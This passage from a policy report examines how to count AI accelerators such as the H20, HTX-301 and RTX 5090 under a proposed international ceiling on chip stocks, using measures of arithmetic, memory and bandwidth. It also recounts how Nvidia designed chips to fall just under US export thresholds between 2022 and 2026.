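New kinds of memory will make capacity harder to interpret. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recommends stacks of flash memory that would each hold 512 gigabytes and could be read as fast as a 48-gigabyte stack of the newest HBM. A chip with eight of them would have as much memory as 51 H100s. But flash wears out when it is rewritten often, so the paper proposes it for data that rarely changes, such as a finished model's parameters. Training changes every parameter at every step. A ceiling aimed at training should therefore count only memory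 that a chip can rewrite continually, while one aimed at inference should count flash as well.

### Interconnect, number formats and stated purpose

In principle, interconnect bandwidth is the best measurement for separating training chips from inference chips. Training moves large volumes of gradients between chips. According to Ma and Patterson, the messages in decode are small and frequent, so delay matters more than bandwidth. A chip whose links have low bandwidth but little delay could therefore serve a large model reasonably well and be awkward to train on.

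However, chipmakers can easily adjust the speed of the links between chips. The first US controls, in 2022, included a limit on this speed. CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the limit, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped it a year later because it thought such chips could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The H20 has the same links as the H100 because Nvidia didn't have to slow them to comply with any rule.

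*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing other high-performance computing. Any such limit would also depend on how far developers can reduce communication in software. Slow links are therefore weak grounds for a large discount, though they are good evidence that a chip will be inconvenient to train on.

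Number formats used to be more useful for telling inference chips from training chips. Inference can use very low-precision numbers, and Patel and Singh describe methods that compress a model's parameters to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. Training at such low precision is harder because gradients vary over many orders of magnitude. Floating-point formats can represent that range because they store an exponent, but integer formats of the same length can't. A chip that handles only 8-bit integers is therefore specialized for inference. But 8-bit floating point is now standard on hardware for both purposes, so most current chips would pass a test for training formats.

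Number formats also distort TPP, because it is calculated at whichever precision gives the highest result. A chip that is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 has a TPP 1.5 times its 8-bit figure. Nvidia's B300 has roughly this speed ratio, so a ceiling based on TPP overstates its capacity for training at 8 bits or more.

The RTX 5090's 16-bit speed halves when it keeps running totals at 32 bits, as training usually requires. Measured that way, it would score 3,352, or 0.21 of an H100 instead of 0.42. A ceiling only for training could specify 32-bit totals. But a missing format should lower a chip's score only modestly, because makers can disable or slow down formats without redesigning the chip, and programmers can sometimes build higher-precision arithmetic out of lower-precision operations.

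The maker's stated purpose is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to manipulate. US controls distinguish chips "designed or marketed" for data centers from other chips, so they don't treat every powerful gaming card as a strategic good. But a company can change its marketing without changing the chip, and a buyer can put a gaming card in a data center. For a limit on chip stocks, stated purpose is useful mainly as a first filter, followed by a physical measurement.

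### Testing the limits on modeled chips

One way to judge a limit is to design the best chip that complies with it. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, did this for the US limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density. They worked out which chip features each rule constrains, searched many designs that comply, and estimated how fast those designs would run language models.

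The best designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decode than a baseline chip that the controls restrict. The roofline model predicts this difference, because the TPP limit caps arithmetic while none of the three limits covers memory bandwidth. A low enough TPP limit can therefore slow training and prefill, but a designer can make up much of the loss in decode.

The existing limits also have side effects. They covered flagship gaming cards as well as data-center chips, because a fast graphics processor has high TPP and high density however it is used. They also raise manufacturing costs, according to *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), EPFL's summary of a talk by Ning. The density limit is a likely cause, since complying with it takes more silicon for the same arithmetic.

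Ning and Wentzlaff instead propose limits on architectural features, the parts inside the chip. They show that these features could replace the marketing-based line between data-center and other chips, and that a policy could leave room for gaming chips whose design inherently limits their AI performance. This is plausible because games and language models use a chip differently. Games depend on units for textures and ray tracing, which language models don't use, and games don't need as much memory bandwidth as an H100 has. But games do use some matrix arithmetic to sharpen images, so a strict limit on it would hurt gamers somewhat.

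Chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in how fast they run a model. Ning and Wentzlaff's most useful result for drafters is that adding architectural limits to TPP made the spread of performance among compliant designs up to 42.4 times narrower. This best-case figure comes from models of inference on hypothetical chips, so it doesn't show that the same limits would predict training speed as well. But it is good evidence that TPP plus a second measure predicts performance better than TPP alone.

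### Chips with less arithmetic and more memory

The second measure will matter more if chipmakers start to design for decode. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote in January 2026 that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for running language models, and that inference versions had usually been scaled-down training chips. They argue that decode needs more memory, more bandwidth and faster links, and that more arithmetic wouldn't help.

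Yuan and Long make the economic case with two ratios. The first is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. They measure arithmetic at 8 bits, which gives 591 operations per byte for the H100; at 16 bits, the figure is 295. If a model's parameters are stored at 4 bits, decode performs about four operations per byte for each user, so an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

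Many current models need far more users. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so each expert handles 1/32 of the tokens and the required number of users rises from 148 to about 4,700. A server with eight H100s has room for about 2,200 long conversations, and in practice it uses around 0.6 percent of its arithmetic capacity on this model.

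The other ratio is arithmetic speed divided by memory capacity, or how much arithmetic a buyer must pay for with each gigabyte. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits. Yuan and Long estimate that the smallest practical GPU system for it, even for one user, is eight H100s, which cost about $350,000. The HTX-301 card costs about $19,000, holds the model, and produces about 16 tokens per second for one user.

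A TPP-based ceiling would undercount this card because its designers cut only processing performance, which is what TPP measures. A party could replace one H100 with 33 of these cards without raising its total. Together, the cards would have eight times the H100's memory bandwidth and more than 200 times its memory.

That understates the cards' output by an amount that depends on what they replace. The figures below use Yuan and Long's decode speeds for DeepSeek-R1, divided by TPP.

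| System | Tokens per second | TPP | Tokens per second per million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s serving 16 users | 270 | 126,592 | about 2,100 |
| Server with 16 HTX-301 chips serving 2 users | 41 | about 940 | about 43,000 |
| One H100 in a 96-GPU cluster serving thousands of users | 2,787 | 15,824 | about 176,000 |

A TPP-based ceiling undercounts the Skymizer chips by a factor of 20 relative to a single server of H100s, but overcounts them by a factor of four relative to a large, busy cluster, which has enough users to make use of its arithmetic capacity. The parties to a ceiling would mostly run large clusters, so chips like the HTX-301 are a smaller loophole for a national AI industry than the single-server comparison suggests. They matter more for a party that wants many small installations in different places.

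These numbers warrant caution because Yuan and Long thank Skymizer's chief executive and product director for help with the card's prices and capabilities, and the card's speed is a rating rather than an independent measurement. They also emphasize that the card avoids scarce HBM, but ordinary memory has become scarce too. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that the cost of ordinary memory rose an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, as manufacturers shifted production to HBM.

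A design with high bandwidth would be a bigger problem for a TPP-based ceiling. *RPU* (2026) describes one that, in simulation, runs a 405-billion-parameter model with up to 18.6 times the throughput of an H100 system at the same power. The industry is moving in this direction. Nvidia is shifting part of decode from its GPUs to chips that keep their memory on the die, according to ABI Research, a consultancy.

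The two ratios could be used to test for inference-oriented chips. Yuan and Long consider a chip well matched to decode if it has fewer than 64 operations per byte of bandwidth and less than 1 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of memory. The HTX-301 scores 36 and 0.06. The H20, which they don't discuss, comes close at 74 and 1.5. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, scores 468 and 13.1, much like the H100 at 591 and 12.4, though it is smaller. The ratios can therefore be used to identify some inference chips but not gaming cards. The test also fails for Groq's chip, which has a compute-to-bandwidth ratio of 9 but a compute-to-memory ratio of 817.

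### Counting the H20 by arithmetic and by memory

The H20 shows how much depends on the choice of measure. By arithmetic, one H20 is

2,368 ÷ 15,824 = 0.15 H100-equivalents.

By memory, it is

96 ÷ 80 = 1.2 H100-equivalents.

The second figure is eight times the first. The next table applies both figures to the cluster limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues set.

| Measure | Limit | Each H20 | Most H20s within the limit | First number over it |
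|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 253,184 TPP | 2,368 TPP | 106 (251,008 TPP) | 107 (253,376 TPP) |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 96 GB | 13 (1,248 GB) | 14 (1,344 GB) |

For training, the arithmetic count is more accurate. Fourteen H20s have the arithmetic of only 2.1 H100s and would need about 56 days at full rated speed to perform 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for approval. A cluster of 106 H20s would need about a week.

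The memory count is a better fit for decode. Fourteen H20s have 56 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, against 54 for 16 H100s, so they can generate text at about the same rate when bandwidth is the constraint. A cluster of 106 H20s could generate text nearly eight times as fast and still pass the arithmetic test.

Under a stock ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents, a party could hold about 334,000 H20s if the chips were counted by arithmetic, but about 41,700 if they were counted by memory. The larger stock would have the training arithmetic of 50,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 400,000.

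It takes 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and 41 by memory, so the choice of measure hardly matters for that card. Adding a memory test to a TPP-based ceiling would therefore count chips like the H20 more strictly without changing how gaming cards count. The test would be harsh on the HTX-301, which would count as 6.4 H100s for its memory despite having a quarter of an H100's bandwidth. Counting by bandwidth instead would rate the H20 at 1.19 H100s, the RTX 5090 at 0.53 and the HTX-301 at 0.24, which is a fairer guide to how much text each can produce. It would also count one Groq chip as 24 H100s, though it takes about 1,700 Groq chips just to hold DeepSeek-R1.

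## How Nvidia designed chips to fit US export thresholds, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia designed the H20 and several other chips to fall just below the export limits that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had set on sales to China. The rules and chips from 2022 to 2026 are the best available evidence of what happens when a rule treats chips differently on either side of a threshold, as a ceiling on chip stocks would if it exempted or discounted some chips.

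### October 2022: a limit on arithmetic and links together

The bureau set its first limits on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required a license for a chip if its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and its arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800. (The bureau renamed this second measure TPP a year later.) In most cases, the bureau would presume that it should refuse the license. Nvidia's A100, the leading data-center chip at the time, has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 4,992, so the bureau had set each threshold at or just below the A100's figure.

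A chip that met only one of the rule's conditions needed no license, so Nvidia slowed the links between its chips but kept their computing speed. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported a month after the rule that Chinese sellers were advertising the resulting A800 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The government had warned Nvidia in August that the A100 would need a license, and the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022.

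The rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the listed link speed, so Nvidia couldn't comply by using a software setting that buyers might reverse. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. A ceiling on chip stocks could use the rule's wording so that a chip counts at the highest speed its owner could restore.

US officials hadn't expected a new chip so soon. According to *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, they thought Chinese buyers would have to settle for the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They had considered that Nvidia might design a chip that stayed under only one of the limits, but assumed this would take the usual several years. Instead, Nvidia modified finished A100s. It builds redundancy into its chips so that it can sell those with manufacturing defects, and it can permanently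 disable parts of a finished chip by blowing fuses inside it. Blowing fuses slowed the A100's links without affecting its arithmetic.

In March 2023, Nvidia confirmed that it had made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia wouldn't give the exact differences, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that the H800's links were about half as fast as the H100's. The H800 kept the H100's full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, and that speed is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

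Lee quoted an analyst who called the A800's slower links a clear downgrade for a data center that uses thousands of chips together. The bureau eventually concluded that the downgrade made little difference to training. Allen's government sources told him that officials knew by December 2022 that sales of these chips would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the government didn't act until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. That figure includes other products, and no precise sales numbers are available for the A800 and H800.

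### October 2023: limits on TPP and performance density

The bureau announced a new rule on October 17, 2023 that dropped the link-speed test. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of its link speed. For chips below 4,800, the limit depended on performance density, as set out in the Federal Register.

| TPP of a data-center chip | Density at which controls began |
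|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | No controls |

The bureau presumed that it should refuse licenses to export top-tier chips (those with a TPP of at least 4,800 or a density of at least 5.92) to China. Exporters could sell the other controlled chips to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object. The bureau created this lower tier for chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models.

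Twenty-three days after the announcement, on November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China and would start mass production within a month. Each chip was just below a different threshold. The figures in the table come from the chips' published specifications and die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Die area | Density | Nearest limit |
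|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 is 1.3 percent below the TPP line and 9 percent below the density line. A TPP of 2,400 was effectively the most Nvidia could offer on a single die without notifying the bureau. A chip with a higher TPP could avoid notification only if its density was less than 1.6. That would take a die of more than 1,500 square millimeters, and chipmaking machines can print only about 860. The L20 is even closer to its density limit, about 2 percent below it. The L2 is much denser than the other two, but its density didn't matter because its TPP was under 1,600.

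Nvidia was quick again because it reused existing dies. The H20 is an H100 die with 78 of its 144 processing blocks in use, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth. The 2022 test of link speed excluded a chip's connections to "volatile memories", which include its main memory, and the 2023 tests used only arithmetic speed and die area. Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's arithmetic speed in the H20, so fast memory was the main feature that could make the H20 worth buying. Because the 2023 rule dropped the link test, Nvidia could also make the H20's links about twice as fast as those of the H800, which it replaced.

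According to Patel and colleagues, the H20 runs large language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. That roughly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, so the figure applies to decode. In prefill, the H20 would be several times slower.

### 2025: licenses, revenue sharing and the B30A

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The requirement thus restricted two properties that the government's published thresholds did not cover.

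The US government said it was concerned that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. US rules already prohibited unlicensed sales for use in supercomputers, which they defined as systems that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million, worth more than $16 billion, which they could have used legally only by spreading them over almost 500 data centers. The think tank considered this unlikely because AI data centers benefit so much from scale. A limit on clusters had been in force throughout, but it had done little to stop buyers from accumulating the chips.

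The license requirement also applied to the MI308, a slower chip that AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, had made for China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments for the H20, and AMD up to $800 million on the MI308.

The government reversed course in July and said it would grant licenses for both chips. In August, the companies agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. But Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20, apparently to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

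Nvidia didn't design its next proposed chip for China, the B30A, to fit under the thresholds. It was reportedly half of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the B300, with one processor die instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight, at about half the price. Its TPP would have been about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's and more than six times the 4,800 limit. The Institute for Progress objected that halving a chip doesn't limit a buyer who can purchase twice as many. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. In November 2025, President Trump refused to allow the sale.

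This objection doesn't apply to a stock ceiling that counts TPP in full, because two B30As would count the same as one B300.

### January 2026: the H200 and case-by-case review

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, with more and faster memory. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. For chips below both of the rule's limits, the bureau would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse.

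| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B30A (reported) | about 30,000 | about 4,000 GB/s |

*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200's figures, and AMD's specifications give the MI325X's. The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit, which suggests that the bureau chose the limit to admit that chip. Nvidia had designed its chips to fit the government's thresholds in 2022 and 2023, but in 2026 the government set thresholds to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

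The B30A fails the TPP test only because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. If the bureau counted only 8-bit arithmetic, the B30A's TPP would be about 20,000, and the chip would pass both tests.

This was the bureau's first published AI chip threshold to include memory bandwidth, as the Institute for Progress had proposed in April 2025. The definition covers all dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) that a chip uses, whether or not it is in the same package, so a chipmaker can't escape the limit by replacing high-bandwidth memory with the cheaper type used in gaming cards. But it doesn't cover memory on the processor die, so the memory bandwidth of Groq's chip would count as zero. A ceiling that uses memory bandwidth should include on-die memory, or at least have a separate rule for chips that store models there.

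Several conditions made it pointless for Nvidia to design another chip only for China, like the A800 or H20. The rule applied only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. For each chip, an exporter could ship to China at most half the volume it had shipped to US customers, so a chip with no US sales would have had an allowance of zero. The exporter also had to explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch.

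The rule is inconsistent about how to measure the 50 percent. Its preamble refers to the quantity of the product shipped, while the regulation itself compares total TPP. The two measures give the same result if every chip of a model has the same speed. If a company sold several versions under one name, it could send the fastest ones to China under a limit on units, but not under a limit on total TPP.

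An independent US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the sale had to test a sample from every shipment before it left the United States. The laboratory checked that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity were no higher than the exporter had stated. The parties to a ceiling could use similar tests to decide how much a new chip should count, although each would want laboratories that it trusted.

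US testing also made the 25 percent fee possible. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing, so the government could charge an import tariff on them. This may have been a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

CNAS estimated that the volume limit, set at half of each chip's US sales, would let China buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, perhaps 85 percent of them to US customers, which would allow China about 850,000. AMD's MI325X added the equivalent of about 40,000 more. If the government had also approved every other chip below the thresholds, including the H100, the total would have been 2.3 million. Because the limit compared cumulative sales since each chip's launch, it worked somewhat like a cap on stock, but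 it rose whenever Americans bought more of the same chip.

CNAS considered the safeguards almost impossible to enforce. Chinese companies could pass chips to one another or rent them to prohibited users through the cloud, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. CNAS also noted that the administration could still approve sales above the thresholds.

### How many chips the United States approved and shipped

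Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and Baidu 43,000. The tables in the records, dated May 11, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

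The total is close to the CNAS estimate, but the AMD approvals are surprisingly large. The bureau approved 300,000 AMD chips, 75,000 for each of four buyers. CNAS had estimated that AMD's worldwide sales of the MI325X were equivalent to 97,000 H200s, which is about 73,000 chips. If that estimate is roughly right, 300,000 MI325Xs would have been far more than half of US sales. Some of the approvals may have been for other AMD chips, or AMD may have expected its US sales to grow. Totals of approved chips can't show whether anyone is within a limit, so a ceiling would need records of the model and number delivered.

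Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, 2026, that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but didn't explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on US technology. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

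Chinese import policy therefore seems to have limited deliveries more than the US volume limit did, so the small number of chips that reached the mainland is not evidence that a 50 percent cap works.

### The dispute over selling the H20

Whether the H20 was a loophole depends on what the October 2023 rule was supposed to achieve. The bureau wrote that it had revised the thresholds to make sure they covered chips for AI training. By that standard, the rule partly worked, because Chinese buyers got a chip with 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the bureau also listed China's deployment of advanced models among its security concerns, and the H20 was better at decode than the chip it had banned.

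The Institute for Progress argued in April 2025 that the government had written the rules before inference became important for developing new models. It estimated that the 1.3 million H20s on order would more than double the number in China. The order was equivalent to about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. Much of the disagreement over the H20 is about which of these measures matters more.

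The argument for selling weaker chips is that Chinese companies will buy accelerators from someone. If they buy from Nvidia, they keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Otherwise they buy from Huawei, which earns more revenue and improves its software as more people use it, until it can compete with US companies in other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a version of this case for the H200 when he said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

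Allen's testimony partly supports this argument. He estimated that a Chinese AI developer like DeepSeek would need several years to move all its work from CUDA to Huawei's software. He also said that buyers underused Huawei's chips partly because the software was immature. If Chinese developers had to switch, they would fix many of the software's problems and would then have little reason to switch back.

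The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei already sold every chip it could make. Five estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 1 to 4 percent of US production. Because China has so few domestic chips, an Nvidia chip adds to its total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The Chinese government can also guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by ordering companies to buy them, regardless of what the United States allows Nvidia to sell.

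Events have mostly supported this reply. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, so offering US chips didn't persuade it to accept dependence on them. But the argument for sales was about the long term, and the sales were interrupted too often to test it properly. The H20 had also become a weak test by late 2025, because Chinese companies had chips that could match it, although not in large numbers.

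This dispute matters less for a stock ceiling than for export controls. A ceiling counts Huawei and Nvidia chips the same way, so replacing one with the other doesn't change how much hardware a party may hold. The disagreement over whether to count the H20 by its arithmetic performance or its memory is still relevant.

### From export thresholds to a ceiling

Nvidia responded to the 2022 and 2023 rules far faster than the government then responded to Nvidia.

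| Limit | How Nvidia got under it | Time until a new chip was reported | Time until the government acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: arithmetic and links | Slower links | 1 month | 12 months |
| October 2023: arithmetic and density | Less arithmetic, with fast memory and links | 23 days (samples) | 18 months |

Nvidia responded quickly because it altered existing chips instead of designing new ones. A drafter should therefore assume that a chipmaker can respond to a new limit within weeks if it only has to disable part of a chip. Only a response that requires a new die will take years. An annual review of counting weights would be quicker than the US government was, but parties could still buy undercounted chips for many months.

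The 2022 rule was especially easy to avoid because it covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could lower whichever property its customers would miss least. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the A800 would still have needed a license because of its arithmetic speed. A ceiling on chip stocks can prevent avoidance by lowering a single property if it scores each chip on two measures and counts the higher score.

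Thresholds also create a large reward for a small change. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a license or notice because its TPP was 32 points below 2,400. A ceiling that counts every chip in proportion to its TPP offers no such reward, because a party could hold only 1.3 percent more chips if each were 1.3 percent slower. Counting slower chips at a discount would restore the reward. If a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents counted chips with a TPP below 2,400 at half their speed, a party could hold about 330,000 chips with a TPP of exactly 2,400, or about 668,000 H20s. Chipmakers would design chips to fall just below that line, as Nvidia did with the bureau's threshold.

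A ceiling has a clear advantage over an export rule because it can cover chips that a party already owns. When the United States tightened its rules in 2023, Chinese companies kept the A800s and H800s they had bought. The bureau also rejected requests for long delays before its rules took effect because it feared stockpiling. If the parties to a ceiling raise a chip's weight, the new weight applies to the whole stock, so buying more of the chip just before the change doesn't help.

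A disadvantage of a ceiling is that the parties have to agree on any correction. The bureau could change its thresholds alone, and it put the 2022 and 2023 rules in place before considering public comments. It still took 12 and 18 months to deal with chips it considered a problem. Under a ceiling, parties that had bought the undercounted chips might veto a correction. Even the US government changed its position on the same chips several times in 2025 and 2026 as it bargained over trade and revenue. The original formula therefore has to be more robust than an export threshold, since the parties may not be able to correct it later.

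A ceiling also has to define what a party holds. US export rules restrict only chips that depend on US technology, but a ceiling has to count every chip that Huawei and other Chinese companies make. It also has to specify when a chip joins a party's stock. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had left the seller's country but hadn't reached the data centers meant to use them, so a treaty that counted only chips installed on the mainland would have missed them all. They match 600,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, 12 times the 50,000 in the earlier examples.

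## Deciding whether to exempt consumer GPUs

The fastest gaming cards matter for a stock ceiling because an RTX 5090 has 42 percent of an H100's TPP, so about 118,000 of them match the 50,000 H100s in the earlier examples. But most gaming cards are in people's homes, where counting them would be slow and intrusive. US export law avoids this problem by treating chips differently depending on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers.

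### The marketing test in US law

The text of the control appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). For a chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", the only threshold is a TPP of 4,800, regardless of performance density.

| TPP | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither |
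|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Controlled, top tier | Controlled, but a license exception is available |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | Depends on performance density | Not controlled |
| Below 1,600 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The marketing test makes the most difference for mid-range cards. Nvidia's RTX 5070, which launched at $549, has a TPP of 1,976 on a die of 263 square millimeters, for a performance density of 7.5. The controls don't cover it as a gaming card, but if Nvidia sold the same chip on a server card, it would be in the top tier with the H100.

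An RTX 5090 has a TPP above 4,800, so an exporter needs either a license or the exception to send one to China. The bureau's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure. The exporter gets a written purchase order, then sends the bureau the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it. The bureau then has 25 days to require a license. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) created a separate, no-notice exception for other restricted destinations. Neither exception covers buyers or uses that other export rules restrict.

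The procedure doesn't suit ordinary retail sales, because gaming cards usually reach customers through distributors and shops. According to the bureau's guidance page, *License exceptions*, each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. The exception is more practical for a company that orders thousands of cards for itself. Regulators should worry most about this kind of buyer, although the bureau would at least learn of the order and could object.

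The exception was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's contents list. It probably survives, because the November 2026 rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule restored licensing by destination, the system the bureau had written the exception for.

### Gaming cards made for China

Nvidia announced in October 2023 that the new controls would affect the RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card at the time, according to WinFuture's *US-Irrsinn* (2026). Two months later, it introduced the RTX 4090D, a version for China with 11 percent fewer processing cores. It did much the same with the next generation.

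| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D (China) | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D (China) | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 (China) | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

The 4090D is 2 percent below the threshold and the 5090D is 1 percent below. For the 5090D, Nvidia kept all the processing cores and reduced only the speed of AI arithmetic, by 29 percent. The 5090D V2, released in August 2025, has a quarter less memory bandwidth than the 5090D. The US government had started to restrict data-center chips by memory bandwidth four months earlier.

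Gamers lose very little from these cuts. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a Russian review of the card, found that the V2 is about 5 percent slower than a standard 5090 at high resolutions and that its limits matter mainly for AI work. A chipmaker can therefore make a card less useful for AI without ruining it for games, which makes an exemption based on specifications more practical.

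But the cuts are too small to solve the problem for a ceiling. A 5090D has 30 percent of an H100's TPP, and US law lets a Chinese buyer import any number of them without telling the bureau. China doesn't appear to have closed its market to them either. The card maker Colorful denies that Beijing ever banned the V2 (Mujtaba 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

### A forecast of stockpiling, two years on

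In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035 and what they could do with them. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* models three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if US limits on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on consumer GPUs stayed about the same. The second scenario, massive legal investment, is an upper bound because imports on that scale would probably provoke a US response. The third assumes better enforcement, so buyers have less access to the market and must smuggle some of their cards.

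IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of cards in ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the leading developers. It would probably add a fifth or less to the computing power that China got from its own AI chips.

That is a modest addition to a national total, but it would be large relative to a ceiling. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025. If the H100 is typical of those data-center GPUs, a million exempt gaming cards could match the training capacity of about 333,000 H100s, more than six times the ceiling of 50,000.

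IAPS expected the speed gap to grow to about five times by 2035, because data-center GPUs were improving faster. But the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

The price advantage has since shrunk. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, when an H100 cost about $31,000, so the gaming card gave between six and seven times as much TPP per dollar. By September 2026, the cheapest US listings were above $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). In October, buyers usually had to pay more than $7,000, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*. At that price, the card has less than twice the TPP per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and no advantage if TPP is calculated with the 32-bit running totals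 that training usually needs.

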